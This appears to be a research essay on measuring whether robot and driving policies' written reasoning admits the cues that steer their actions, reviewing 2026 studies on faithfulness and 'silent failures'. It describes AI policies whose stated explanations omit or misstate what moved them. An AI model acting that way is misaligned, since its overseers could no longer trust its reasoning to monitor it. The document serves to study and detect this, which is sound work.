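1. Choose a cue and write down in advance which action it should favour.
2. Run matched pairs. Each pair has the same scene, instruction and random seed, once with the cue and once without it. Repeat this over many seeds.
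3. Measure how much more often, or how much further, the action goes the cue's way when the cue is present.
4. Grade the reasoning for mentions and admissions of the cue.
5. Have people grade a sample of the same texts to check the grader.

### Irrelevant cues and relevant changes

The cue should give the robot no reason to act differently. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026), a study of how to choose training demonstrations for robots, calls a change in the image task-preserving if an expert would still take the same action. A sticker on a bin normally meets this standard, but a pedestrian stepping into the road does not, because a good driver would brake.

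Adding a pedestrian tests whether the reasoning and the action both respond to a change in the scene. Foutter and colleagues ran a similar test, using Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes. They scored the reasoning and the planned path separately, then checked whether the path responded for the reason given in the text. Their best model's reasoning responded appropriately in 18.2% of cases and its path in 31.8%, but the path responded for the stated reason in only 7.6%. A low score means that the policy missed something important or explained its response badly. The test doesn't measure whether a sticker would bias the policy.

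It's still worth running both tests on the same policy, because a policy that ignored its cameras would never follow a sticker and would look unbiased. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, designed a score for robot arms that closes this loophole. They make some edits that should leave the action alone, such as adding an object away from the arm's path, and others that should change it by a known amount, such as naming a different object. They get the known amount by comparing two expert recordings that start from the same state. The score is:

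score = 2 × S × (1 − R) ÷ (S + 1 − R)

S is the share of the required change that the policy makes when its action should change. R is how much the action changes when it should stay the same, relative to the size of the normal action. A policy that ignores every edit has an R of 0 but also an S of 0, so it scores zero.

People don't always agree on what is relevant. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, pairs of annotators agreed on relevance in 85% to 92% of cases. An experimenter could show several people the scene with and without the cue, ask what the robot should do in each, and drop any cue that changes their answers.

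The cue must also favour a particular action. Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, blurred and partly covered a driving policy's camera images. This can show how sensitive the path is to a damaged image, but a blur doesn't favour left or right, so there is no cued action to count.

Writing the prediction down before the test stops an experimenter from treating whatever shift appears as the expected one. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) did this in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, a study of edited reasoning on a simulated arm. They gave the policy an instruction that named the wrong objects, along with the reasoning it would have written for the correct instruction. They predicted that its success rate would fall 5 to 15 percentage points below normal, but it fell 38 points.

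### Four kinds of cue

The examples in this table are invented. In each one, the task gives the robot no reason to prefer either option.

| Kind of cue | Example | Expected shift | Sentence that would count as an admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor | Two identical blocks are equally easy to reach, and a toy car stands behind the right one | The arm picks the right block more often | "I'm taking the right block because the toy car is next to it." |
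| Object placement | Two identical cups are equally far from the gripper, and one is in the middle of the table | The arm picks the middle cup more often | "I'm taking this cup because it is in the middle of the table." |
| Instruction phrasing | The instruction ends with "use the left or right bin" | The arm uses the left bin more often | "I'm using the left bin because the instruction names it first." |
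| Prior-episode record | A log in the robot's input notes that the last cup went into the left bin | The arm uses the left bin more often | "I'm using the left bin because the last cup went there." |

Small details can turn these cues into good reasons. If the middle cup were also closer, the arm could sensibly choose it to save time. If the log recorded that the right bin had jammed, following the log would be reasonable.

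Each cue also needs a comparison input that leaves the cue out. For the instruction, this could be "use either bin", because comparing "left or right" with "right or left" would combine the effects of two opposing cues. For the log, it could be an entry of the same length that doesn't name a bin.

The choice of distractor also matters. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that objects from a policy's training tasks strongly attract the arm, even when the instruction asks for something else. A familiar object may therefore be a stronger cue than a toy car the policy has never seen. Finding no effect with one distractor doesn't show that other distractors would have none.

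The cue must also have room to change the robot's behavior. If the arm already uses the left bin in 98 of 100 runs, a sticker there can hardly raise the rate. Moving the sticker to the right bin would make a better test.

### Running matched pairs

Many policies start each action from random noise, so an arm can move differently in two runs of the same scene. The noise floor is the variation that appears when only the random seed changes. The experimenter measures it by running the scene without the cue on many seeds.

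Changing only the random seed can change the reasoning too, as Mayumu and colleagues found in 88 of 100 driving clips. If the reasoning changes after the sticker appears, that is therefore weak evidence that the sticker caused the change.

Using the same seed for both runs in a pair removes some of this variation, but full runs can still differ. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, Abbas and Seraj (2026) repeated runs of an unchanged policy, π0.5, on a simulated arm with the same seeds, and about a third of the paired outcomes flipped between success and failure. On one task, the policy succeeded in 14 of 16 runs the first time and 8 of 16 the second. An experimenter who had added a sticker before the second set could easily have mistaken it for the cause of the drop.

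This is why the test needs so many pairs. Abbas and Seraj calculated how large a change must be for a paired comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it, if about 30% of pairs had different outcomes.

| Matched pairs | Detectable change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 32 | 27 |
| 64 | 19 |
| 128 | 14 |
| 256 | 10 |

Running more seeds on one scene doesn't show whether the result applies to other scenes. Trinh and colleagues ran 60 episodes of each of ten tasks in every condition, averaged the episodes for each task, and treated the ten averages as their data. Treating all 600 episodes as independent would have made the result look more certain than it was. Similarly, testing 200 pairs with one sticker and two bins gives a precise result only for that arrangement.

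Experimenters should also choose the cue on one set of seeds and measure its effect on another. Someone who tries 20 stickers and reports the strongest result has probably picked one that benefited from chance. Abbas and Seraj guarded against a similar problem by developing changes to their policy on practice seeds and scoring the final version on new ones.

### Why score the first action?

A robot's actions affect what it sees next. Suppose a sticker makes the arm move slightly to the left. Its wrist camera then shows more of the left bin, which may draw the arm further left. By the end of the run, the sticker's direct effect is mixed with the effects of every later movement.

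The policy's written reasoning also changes as the arm moves. Once the arm is above the left bin, "the left bin is closer" is both true and a sensible reason to use it. If the reasoning doesn't mention the sticker at that point, the omission is much harder to interpret. The experimenter should score the first action after the cue appears, together with the reasoning the policy wrote just before it.

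For many policies, the first action is a short series of movements. DeepThinkVLA, the policy that Trinh and colleagues tested, writes its reasoning, outputs ten movements, and then looks at the scene again. Those ten movements would count as one action.

An experimenter can run the test without moving the robot, by saving the camera images and the robot's state at one moment and giving them to the policy with and without the cue. Abbas and Seraj used this method with an instruction to put "the cube then the banana in the bowl". The arm often let go of the cube too early, so they saved 21 of those moments and replayed them with different wording but the same images, robot state and starting noise. The policy still produced the early release in all 21 cases when they renamed the cube, but in only one to three when they moved "in the bowl" next to the cube.

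Sometimes the first action comes too early to show a choice, for example when the arm lifts a cup before moving towards a bin. In that case, the experimenter can save the state just before the arm commits to a bin and add the cue there.

Full runs still help show whether a small early shift changes what the robot eventually does, but success rates can miss which object it was moving toward. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, changed an instruction to name a different object in the same scene. In simulation, π0.5 still approached the original object in 86.5% of trials but completed the original task in only 69.5%. Counting only completed tasks would have missed about a fifth of the approaches.

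### Measuring the cue effect

When the robot chooses between options, the calculation is simple:

cue effect = P(cued action with cue) − P(cued action without cue)

P is the share of runs in which the robot takes the cued action. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the experimenter can use McNemar's test, as Balasubramanian and colleagues did for pairs of questions. It looks only at pairs in which the two choices differ:

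test statistic = (a − b)² ÷ (a + b)

Here, *a* is the number of pairs in which the arm took the cued option only with the cue, and *b* is the number in which it did so only without the cue. If the cue had no effect, the result would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

Continuous motion needs a measure with a direction. Driving studies often use average displacement error (ADE), the average distance between matching points on two trajectories. This can show how far a path moved, but a shift towards the cue and an equal shift away from it get the same score. A signed measure separates them:

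signed displacement = (endpoint with cue − endpoint without cue) · u

The endpoint is where the first action would leave the gripper. The arrow *u* has length one and points from the gripper's starting position towards the cued object. The dot means that only movement along the arrow counts. If the cued object is directly to the left and the endpoint shifts two centimetres left and one centimetre forward, the score is +2 centimetres. A shift to the right would give a negative score.

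The experimenter averages this measure over all the pairs and compares the average with the noise floor, which is the measure's spread across runs that differ only in their seed. Suppose the spread (the standard deviation) is 2 centimetres and the cue's average effect is 0.3 centimetres. With 200 pairs, the effect might be just distinguishable from chance, but it would still be small compared with the arm's normal variation.

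An action can also include rotation and gripper opening, which have different units. *It's Not Just More Demos* uses statistics from the training demonstrations to put each part of the action on a common scale before measuring the change. It also notes that a large change isn't necessarily a mistake, and that both actions may differ from what an expert would do.

### Grading the reasoning

The action and the reasoning come together in the silent-failure rate:

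silent-failure rate = runs that follow the cue without admitting it ÷ all runs with the cue

This rate is low whenever the robot rarely follows the cue, so the experimenter should also report the admission rate among the runs where the robot followed it. The binary score in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* had a similar problem. An explanation could fail only if the model's answer had changed, which was uncommon, so every model scored at least 0.858 out of 1.

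The grader can use the same three labels as Balasubramanian and colleagues: relied on, discarded or unmentioned. Only "relied on" counts as an admission. Some cases are hard to grade because robot policies' reasoning often follows a fixed format. A sticker in a routine list of detected objects counts only as a mention. "I'll use the left bin, which has a sticker" is less clear. The experimenter should decide how to grade such sentences before seeing the results.

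The grader shouldn't know whether the cue was present or what the arm did. It should also grade texts from runs without the cue, to catch false alarms.

People then need to check the grader. Rahimiakbar and colleagues had two annotators review 100 responses for references to a cue. The annotators agreed on 86.4% of the judgements about image cues and 91.2% of those about text cues, so even people find some cases difficult. Foutter and colleagues, who used Gemini as their grader, had four people check 100 reasoning traces from driving policies. Gemini's grades matched the majority view 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the part of the reasoning.

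A high agreement rate can be misleading if admissions are rare. If only 5 of 100 texts contain an admission of the cue, a grader that never finds one will still be right 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement with what chance would produce. A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Foutter and colleagues reported scores from 0.52 to 0.83 for Gemini against the human majority. The human sample should include many texts that the grader marked as admissions, since a random sample might contain very few.

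### Controls

The first control is the repeats with different seeds described above. The second is a neutral edit about the same size as the cue. It is needed because adding a sticker with an image editor may also alter the lighting or texture around it, and the policy could react to those changes. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* removed objects from pictures and found that simply redrawing the image changed some of one model's answers.

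A neutral edit for a sticker could be a plain patch of the same size placed midway between the bins. For an instruction, it could be a paraphrase that favours neither option. Manalu and colleagues used paraphrases this way when they edited the reasoning of driving policies. They measured how far a change in meaning moved the path, then subtracted how far a paraphrase moved it in the same scene.

A person should also check the edited images. Manalu and colleagues rejected those that still showed signs of a removed object, such as the red glare of a missing car's taillights. Filtering can still miss errors; an audit of 141 examples in the object-removal study found that the edit and its description were correct in 88%.

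The third control is a question that checks whether the policy can see the cue, such as "Which bin has a sticker on it?" If the policy can't answer, it may fail to mention the sticker in its reasoning because it can't see it. The question belongs in a separate run, because asking it during the main test would draw attention to the sticker.

For policies that can't answer questions, researchers can train a classifier, called a probe, on the internal states, as they did with ORION. Jiang and colleagues' probes identified the object named in an instruction with high accuracy, even though the arms usually went to a different object. A successful probe or a correct answer therefore shows that the information is available, but not that it affected the action. A wrong answer doesn't rule out an effect, since the cue might influence the movement without the policy being able to describe it.

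### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter runs 200 matched pairs of trials in which a robot arm chooses between two bins. The trials in each pair are identical except that one has a sticker on one of the bins. The arm chooses that bin in 80 of the trials with the sticker and 20 of the trials without it. In 24 of the 80 trials where the arm chose the bin with the sticker, the robot's stated reasoning includes the sticker as an influence on its choice.

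The cue effect is 80/200 − 20/200, or 30 percentage points. The raw admission rate is 24/80, which also happens to be 30%. The silent-failure rate is 56/200, or 28%.

As in the tests on text models, some of the 80 choices would have happened without the cue. If the sticker never turns the arm away from its bin, the 20 runs that chose that bin without the sticker would also choose it with the sticker, so the sticker caused the other 60 choices.

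The experimenter doesn't know which of the 80 texts belong to the 60 choices that the sticker changed. As many as 20 of the 24 admissions could come from the other 20 runs, which would leave 4 among the 60. Alternatively, all 24 could be among the 60. The true admission rate is therefore between 4/60 and 24/60, or 7% to 40%.

The sticker might also turn the arm away from the bin in some runs, perhaps by making the bin harder to recognise. In that case, fewer of the 80 choices would have happened without the sticker, so more of them would be due to it.

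| Runs in which the sticker turns the arm away | Choices due to the sticker | Possible admission rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 7% to 40% |
| 10 | 70 | 20% to 34% |
| 20 | 80 | 30% |

All of these results fall between 7% and 40%, so that range holds even if the assumption is wrong. But it doesn't include sampling error. With only 80 texts, even the raw rate of 30% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21% to 41%.

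The silent-failure rate has the same problem. If the sticker caused 60 choices, between 36 and 56 of them were silent failures, or 18% to 28% of all runs with the sticker.

Replaying saved moments can narrow the range. If repeating a moment with the same noise always gives the same action, the experimenter can tell from each pair whether the sticker changed the choice, and can grade only the texts from pairs where it did. If 9 of 60 such texts mentioned the sticker's influence, the rate would be 15%.

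This works less well when the policy chooses its words partly at random. Once the sticker changes one word, the same random numbers apply to a different sentence, so some later differences may still be due to chance. Trinh and colleagues had their policy always write the most likely next word, which removes this source of variation.

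## Do driving models admit what in the scene moved the car?

Two 2026 studies come closest to answering this question. Both altered a driving policy's camera images, then compared its new reasoning and path with the old ones. Mayumu and colleagues damaged the images, while Manalu and colleagues erased objects from them. Neither study planted a cue that favoured a particular action.

Both studies tested a version of Alpamayo-R1 trained only on labelled examples, without the reinforcement learning described in NVIDIA's paper. Manalu and colleagues also tested its successor, Alpamayo-1.5, as well as AutoVLA and ORION. Neither study covers NVIDIA's newest and largest model in the family, Alpamayo 2 Super, whose weights came out in August 2026 according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* page.

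### Damaged camera images

Mayumu and colleagues ran Alpamayo-R1 three times on each of 100 driving clips, changing only the random seed. They then blurred the front camera's frames, covered 10% of the picture with a rectangle, and ran the policy again. This gave 265 usable results, which they sorted by whether the text and the path had changed.

| Text | Path | Runs | Share | Their label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
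| Changed | Changed | 221 | 83.4% | Faithful |
| Same | Changed | 38 | 14.3% | Silent failure |
| Changed | Same | 5 | 1.9% | Reason-only shift |
| Same | Same | 1 | 0.4% | Robust |

The silent failures worried them most, because someone monitoring the car through its text would have seen nothing unusual.

The 221 runs labelled faithful are less reassuring than they sound, because the text only had to change along with the path, not mention the damage. A sentence that switched from "keep distance to the lead vehicle" to "keep lane since the road is clear" would count as faithful, even though the camera was blurred and partly covered. If the blur hid the lead vehicle, the policy may really have driven on because the road looked clear, but the sentence still wouldn't tell a reader that the damage had changed the car's path.

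In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) ran a larger test of the same policy at NVIDIA. They found that its explanations gave no sign of degraded images and described the lane ahead as clear with the same confidence whether the images were clean or corrupted. NVIDIA's labelling scheme lists visibility among the factors annotators can cite, so the policy's training allowed for explanations that mention it.

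Some of the texts may also have changed by chance, since the reasoning already varied with the seed in 88 of the 100 clips. That figure compares three texts per clip, while the damage test compares two. If "inconsistent" means that a clip's three texts weren't all identical, then two or three of the three pairs differed in each inconsistent clip, and the seed alone would change the text in 59% to 88% of pairs. After the damage, the text changed in 226 of 265 pairs (85%), so the damage may have added anywhere from 0 to 27 percentage points.

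Mayumu and colleagues don't state whether each damaged run reused the seed of the original. Priyadershi and Frtunikj reused the seed and applied eight kinds of damage, including fog, darkness and camera noise, to 1,996 clips. The text changed in 34% of the 15,968 pairs of original and damaged runs, ranging from 17% in light fog to 53% under the heaviest noise. Of the changed texts, 98.9% named a different action or object, so few were harmless rewordings. The two studies damaged the images differently, but the gap between 34% and 85% suggests that chance produced many of the text changes in the smaller study.

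Chance affects the paths too, because each one starts from random noise. Mayumu and colleagues report that 97.7% of paths changed after the damage, but they don't report how large a difference counted as a change or how often a new random seed alone would have changed the path. So it is unclear how many of their 38 silent failures came from the damage.

The larger study gives firmer evidence that such failures happen. In about 7,000 of its pairs, the path changed by more than 5 metres, and in roughly a third of these the text was identical. Those identical-text cases make up about 15% of all pairs, close to the 14.3% in the smaller study, although the two studies may define a change differently. The seed was also the same within each pair, so the damaged images must have changed the path in some way other than through the text.

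The 5-metre figure may make the difference between the paths seem larger than it is. The formula appears to combine the differences at all 64 points of the path into one number. If so, a shift of about 60 centimetres at every point would produce 5 metres.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also found that the path moved an average of 21.8 metres on the same measure when the text changed, and 4.1 metres when it didn't. They suggest using changes in the text as a warning of trouble, but caution that the same visual information may affect both the text and the path without either controlling the other. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested corrupted instructions instead of damaged images and found only a weak correlation between changes in the text and changes in the path.

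### What the text leaves out

Mayumu and colleagues also compared the text from undamaged runs with labels of the objects around the car. In 94 of 282 runs, the text did not mention a pedestrian they considered relevant, which they call a critical safety blind spot.

These 94 omissions shouldn't be counted as cases of hidden influence. The study treated pedestrians as relevant if they were within 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and within 15 metres to either side, which could include someone standing on the pavement whom the car had already passed. NVIDIA trained the policy to mention only what affects its decision, so leaving that person out could be correct. An omission would be a silent failure only if the pedestrian had changed the car's path, and the study didn't test this by removing the pedestrians.

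### A definition that disconnected policies can meet

Mayumu and colleagues also propose a mathematical condition for faithful reasoning. With R for the reasoning, T for the trajectory and X for the input, it is:

I(R; T | X) ≈ 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning reveals about the trajectory to someone who already knows the input. The paper argues that this should be close to zero, because reasoning grounded in the scene shouldn't add anything the scene doesn't already determine.

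However, a policy can meet this condition even if its text and trajectory never interact. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle equally well on either side. One policy picks "left" or "right" at random, writes it down, and then drives that way. Its side can be predicted from the text but not from the scene alone, so the mutual information is one bit and the policy fails. A second policy writes "left" or "right" at random and separately picks a side at random. Its text doesn't help predict its path, so the mutual information is zero and the policy passes.

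A deterministic policy also passes, whatever it writes, because the input completely determines its path.

Some existing designs resemble the second policy. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models, describes architectures that produce text and a trajectory from shared visual features, without making the trajectory explicitly depend on the text. The condition can't distinguish these from a policy whose reasoning determines its action. Mayumu and colleagues don't calculate this quantity for Alpamayo-R1, so the problem doesn't affect their counts.

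### Erasing the object that the text cites

Manalu and colleagues started from the policy's own explanation. If the stated reason for moving right was a stopped truck, they erased the truck and ran the policy again.

They used software to find the cited object in each camera's video and trace its outline from frame to frame, then corrected the outlines by hand. To choose an image editor, they had five people rate the results of three candidates. The winner, ObjectClear, scored 4.61 out of 5 and could also remove an object's shadow and reflections. They prepared edits for 157 objects cited by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 cited by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 cited by AutoVLA. They left the car's recent motion and any written instructions unchanged.

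The new reasoning consistently stopped citing the erased object, which shows that the text depends on the camera input and doesn't just repeat a stock phrase. However, a video-captioning program with no connection to the steering could do the same.

The new path didn't always match the newly stated manoeuvre. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's stated plan was to nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of the lane. With the truck erased, the stated plan was to nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same.

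This could mean the truck had little effect on the original path, despite being the stated reason for it. The car's motion history, which the researchers left unchanged, might have kept it on course. Manalu and colleagues inspected all the results for such mismatches but don't report how many they found.

They also don't compare against a neutral edit, such as erasing an object the text didn't cite, so the editing itself may cause part of any change in the path.

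### Replacing the reasoning

In a separate experiment, Manalu and colleagues left the images unchanged and replaced the policy's reasoning before the policy produced a path. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM, a driving dataset with language annotations, and 349 events from PhysicalAI-AV, the NVIDIA dataset that also supplied the clips for the blur test.

They tried five edits. Two removed the content by deleting the text or replacing it with dots of the same length. The other three changed the decision by inserting one from another scene, having a language model rewrite it, or negating it with a fixed template.

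They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase from the effect of each edit. For scale, they also blanked the cameras, which moved the path by 2.4 to 3.3 metres on average. The table gives the effect of each edit as a percentage of that movement, calculated from their average displacements.

| Policy and dataset | Deleted | Dots | Another scene's decision | Rewritten decision | Negated decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
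| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 10.1% | 1.4% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | −0.7% | 4.4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 19.5% | 18.3% |

The paths of AutoVLA and ORION changed more when their reasoning text was removed than when it was rewritten to give a different decision. For ORION, changing the decision moved the path slightly less than paraphrasing the text did. Both policies seem to need something where the reasoning goes, but its meaning has little influence on where the car drives.

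Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. All three changes to the decision moved its path, but deleting the text had barely more effect than paraphrasing it. The path can therefore respond to the text's meaning, even though the policy can produce much the same path without any text.

The largest effect on Alpamayo-1.5 was 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Manalu and colleagues take this as a sign of weak coupling, but the percentage isn't the text's share of the decision. Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, whereas many of the edits concern small manoeuvres. If an edit changed "nudge right" to "nudge left", a car that followed it completely might move only a metre or two from its original path. The measure also leaves out direction, so it can't show whether the car moved in the way the edited text described.

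Other researchers who edited Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning reached conflicting conclusions, with *VLADriveBench* reporting a strong effect on its actions and *CausalDriveBench* no measurable one.

Comparing the two Alpamayo models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Only the newer model was trained with it, but NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* lists other changes in that model, including support for navigation guidance and questions from users.

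### Does the car go the way the text says?

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited text matched the path. They selected runs in which the text specified going left or right, then looked at which side the path ended on.

| Policy and dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Distance between the median "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
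| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | Not reported |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

AutoVLA's high score doesn't show that its reasoning steers the car. The model also receives driving instructions, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a left turn. The editing experiment supports this explanation, because changing the decision in AutoVLA's text usually had little effect on the car's path.

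The Alpamayo results look far worse, no better than a coin toss. They also seem to contradict Mayumu and colleagues, who found that Alpamayo-R1's path matched its text in 100% of cases when the text mentioned keeping the lane or nudging. Both studies used clips from the same dataset and the same three random seeds.

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because Manalu and colleagues left out "keep lane" cases, which don't commit the car to going left or right. The studies do conflict over nudges, probably because they scored sideways motion differently.

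Mayumu and colleagues give rules for three actions. To match "stop", the car's speed must be below 0.5 metres per second at the end of the path. To match "decelerate", it must slow down by more than a set amount. To match "turn", it must move more than one metre sideways in the stated direction. They don't give a rule for "keep lane" or "nudge", or report how many nudges they scored. If their rule for a nudge accepted small movements in either direction, a perfect score would be easy to get.

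The other results suggest speed was the bigger problem. The path matched the text in 62.1% of cases for "stop" and 69.0% for "decelerate". In some of the failures, the car may still have been braking for a distant traffic light when the path ended. The average score across all runs was only 48.3%, lower than for any of the four actions, so runs outside these categories must have scored much worse or counted as failures for some other reason.

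Manalu and colleagues' rule is clear, but it suits turns better than nudges. In *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA defines an in-lane nudge as a temporary shift that doesn't cross the lane line. A car could move left around a bin and return to the centre before the path ends, in which case its endpoint wouldn't show the nudge.

Bends in the road cause another problem. Measured from the direction in which the car was first pointing, a bend shifts the endpoint sideways by approximately:

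sideways shift = distance² ÷ (2 × radius of the bend)

A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds. On a gentle bend with a radius of 2 kilometres, its endpoint shifts by about one metre, enough to cancel a one-metre nudge. Manalu and colleagues don't mention correcting for the shape of the road.

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, give an example from Alpamayo-1.5. The text called for a nudge left because a rubbish bin was sticking out into the lane. The lane curved right, and the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. Relative to the lane's centre, though, the car had moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, which matches the text. A rule that used only the endpoint would have counted this as a contradiction.

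Yu and colleagues had four AI models judge whether paths matched the text, first from the path's coordinates alone and then with measurements relative to the lane added. All four became more accurate with the lane measurements. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, went from wrongly flagging 15 of 74 matching pairs as mismatches to wrongly flagging 4.

Bends could therefore explain much of the coin-toss result for the Alpamayo models, but perhaps not all of it. Left and right bends should partly cancel out over more than a hundred scenes, so if the cars were nudging as stated, the typical "left" and "right" endpoints should be some distance apart. The measured distance was almost zero. This could mean that the text often had no connection to the path, or that many cars had returned to the centre of the lane by the end.

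Human judgments of whether Alpamayo-1.5's path matches its text fall between the two extremes. Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of text and path in a simulator and set aside 50 whose text was wrong about the scene, unsafe or illogical. The path matched the text in 74 of the remaining 100. Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

That 74% isn't directly comparable with either earlier result, because it includes changes of speed and leaves out bad explanations. One person labelled most of the pairs, although a second person agreed on all ten that both checked. Still, the 74% suggests that the true score is better than chance but less than perfect. A better test of nudges would measure the car's largest shift from the lane centre in the stated direction, anywhere along its path.

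### Which half of the test does each design cover?

None of these designs covers both halves of a biasing-cue test, and most cover neither completely.

| Design | Action half | Reasoning half |
|---|---|---|
| Blur and partly cover the image | Partly: it measures whether the path changes, but predicts no direction | No: it checks whether the text changes, not whether it cites the damage |
| Erase a cited object | No: the object may be a good reason to act differently | Partly: it checks whether the text stops citing an absent object, but not whether it admits a bias |
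| Replace the reasoning | No: it changes the text and leaves the scene alone | No: it checks whether the text affects the path |
| Compare stated and actual direction | No: it changes nothing in the scene | No: it checks whether the text describes the path |

Erasing a cited object can expose a false explanation. If a model's explanation is that the car is slowing for a truck, but the car slows just as much with the truck erased, the truck probably wasn't the reason, or at least wasn't the only one. A biasing-cue test looks for cues that influenced the car but that the explanation leaves out, and erasing cited objects can't find those.

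Suppose a bright billboard makes the car drift left, but the model's explanation cites a parked truck on the right. Manalu and colleagues' method would erase the truck because the explanation mentions it, and would leave the billboard in every version of the video. The researchers might discover that the truck didn't matter, but they couldn't detect the billboard's effect.

To find an influence like that, researchers would have to choose the object without looking at the policy's explanation. They could use the same editing tools to erase billboards that give the driver no reason to move, then measure whether the car stays closer to the centre of its lane. If it does, they could count how often the explanations for the original scenes cite the billboard as a reason for the drift.

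## Which objects and placements move a robot arm, and is its reasoning checked?

Researchers who study robot arms already decide for themselves which objects to change, partly because most of the policies they test write no explanation to choose objects from. They move, add or remove an object and record what the arm does. These experiments test the arm's actions well and find large effects, but they almost never check the policy's reasoning.

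Much of this work uses LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Policies are trained on demonstrations of these tasks and usually tested on the same tasks, with the objects shifted too slightly for a person to notice. A policy can therefore score above 90% by repeating a familiar movement, whether or not it locates the bottle.

### Arms that return to the old place

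*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made bigger changes and tested OpenVLA, π0.5 and its predecessor π0. When the salad dressing was replaced with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When the dressing was taken away, the arm closed on the empty spot. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once the object was moved more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, and π0.5 did so at roughly 0.4.

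In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same. They recorded where the gripper first closed, because a lower success rate doesn't show where the arm went instead. In one task, the butter was where the soup had been in training, so a gripper that went to the soup's old position would close on the butter.

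Five of the six policies closed the gripper at the old place in 796 of 800 runs and never on the requested object. The sixth, π0.5, closed it at the old place in 121 of 200 runs and on the requested object in 42. In 14 of those 42 runs, the object happened to be at a spot used in other training tasks, so the arm may have been repeating a trained movement there too.

The old place resembles a biasing cue, because it draws the arm to a predictable spot and the task gives no reason to go there. But a policy that ignored its cameras would produce the same result. Unlike adding a sticker, the swap also changes where the arm should go.

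### Is the habit tied to the scene or the instruction?

After the swap, the old place is where the arm always went in that scene, and also where it always went when asked for the soup. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues left a scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. They chose objects that had stood somewhere else in their own training demonstrations. The gripper could then close in three informative places:

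- If it closes where the scene's original task took it, the policy is following the scene.
- If it closes where the requested object stood in its own demonstrations, the policy is following the instruction to a remembered place.
- If it closes on the requested object, the policy has probably found it in the image.

| Policy | Runs | Scene's usual place | Requested object's usual place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
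|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

Three policies mostly followed the scene and three mostly followed the instruction. Only 2 of the 1,000 runs ended on the requested object. If these policies wrote reasoning, an accurate explanation of the first habit would be "I'm reaching here because this is where I go at this table", and of the second, "I'm reaching here because the orange juice is usually here". A grader looking only for the first explanation could miss the second.

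The researchers also checked whether π0.5 could still locate the moved object. Inside the model, the object's name was still linked to the right part of the image. They then blocked one connection at a time. Without the route that carries the instruction through the image, the arm reached the moved object in 0 of 200 runs, compared with 29, on a stricter count, when nothing was blocked. Without the direct route from instruction to action, it reached the object in 64. So π0.5 could often locate the object, and this influenced the arm, but the arm usually went to the remembered place instead.

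A policy with the same conflict could accurately describe where the soup is in its stated reasoning and still send the arm to the butter. Checking that reasoning against the scene would reveal no error.

### Familiar objects

*When Vision Overrides Language* comes closer to a matched comparison because it includes a test with the cue removed. The researchers gave OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 new instructions in familiar LIBERO scenes and recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object or the one from the scene's training task. OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in 4.7% of runs and the training-task object in 83.6%. For π0.5, the figures were 30.8% and 65.6%.

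The researchers then removed the familiar object from one group of scenes and kept the new instructions. On average, the policies touched the requested object in 64.4% of runs, up from 39.0%. The familiar object's presence had therefore lowered this rate by about 25 percentage points, with a similar drop for each policy.

That is close to a cue effect, but it measures how often the arm went to the right object rather than the familiar one. The comparison also lacks a neutral edit, and removing any object might help just by making the table less crowded.

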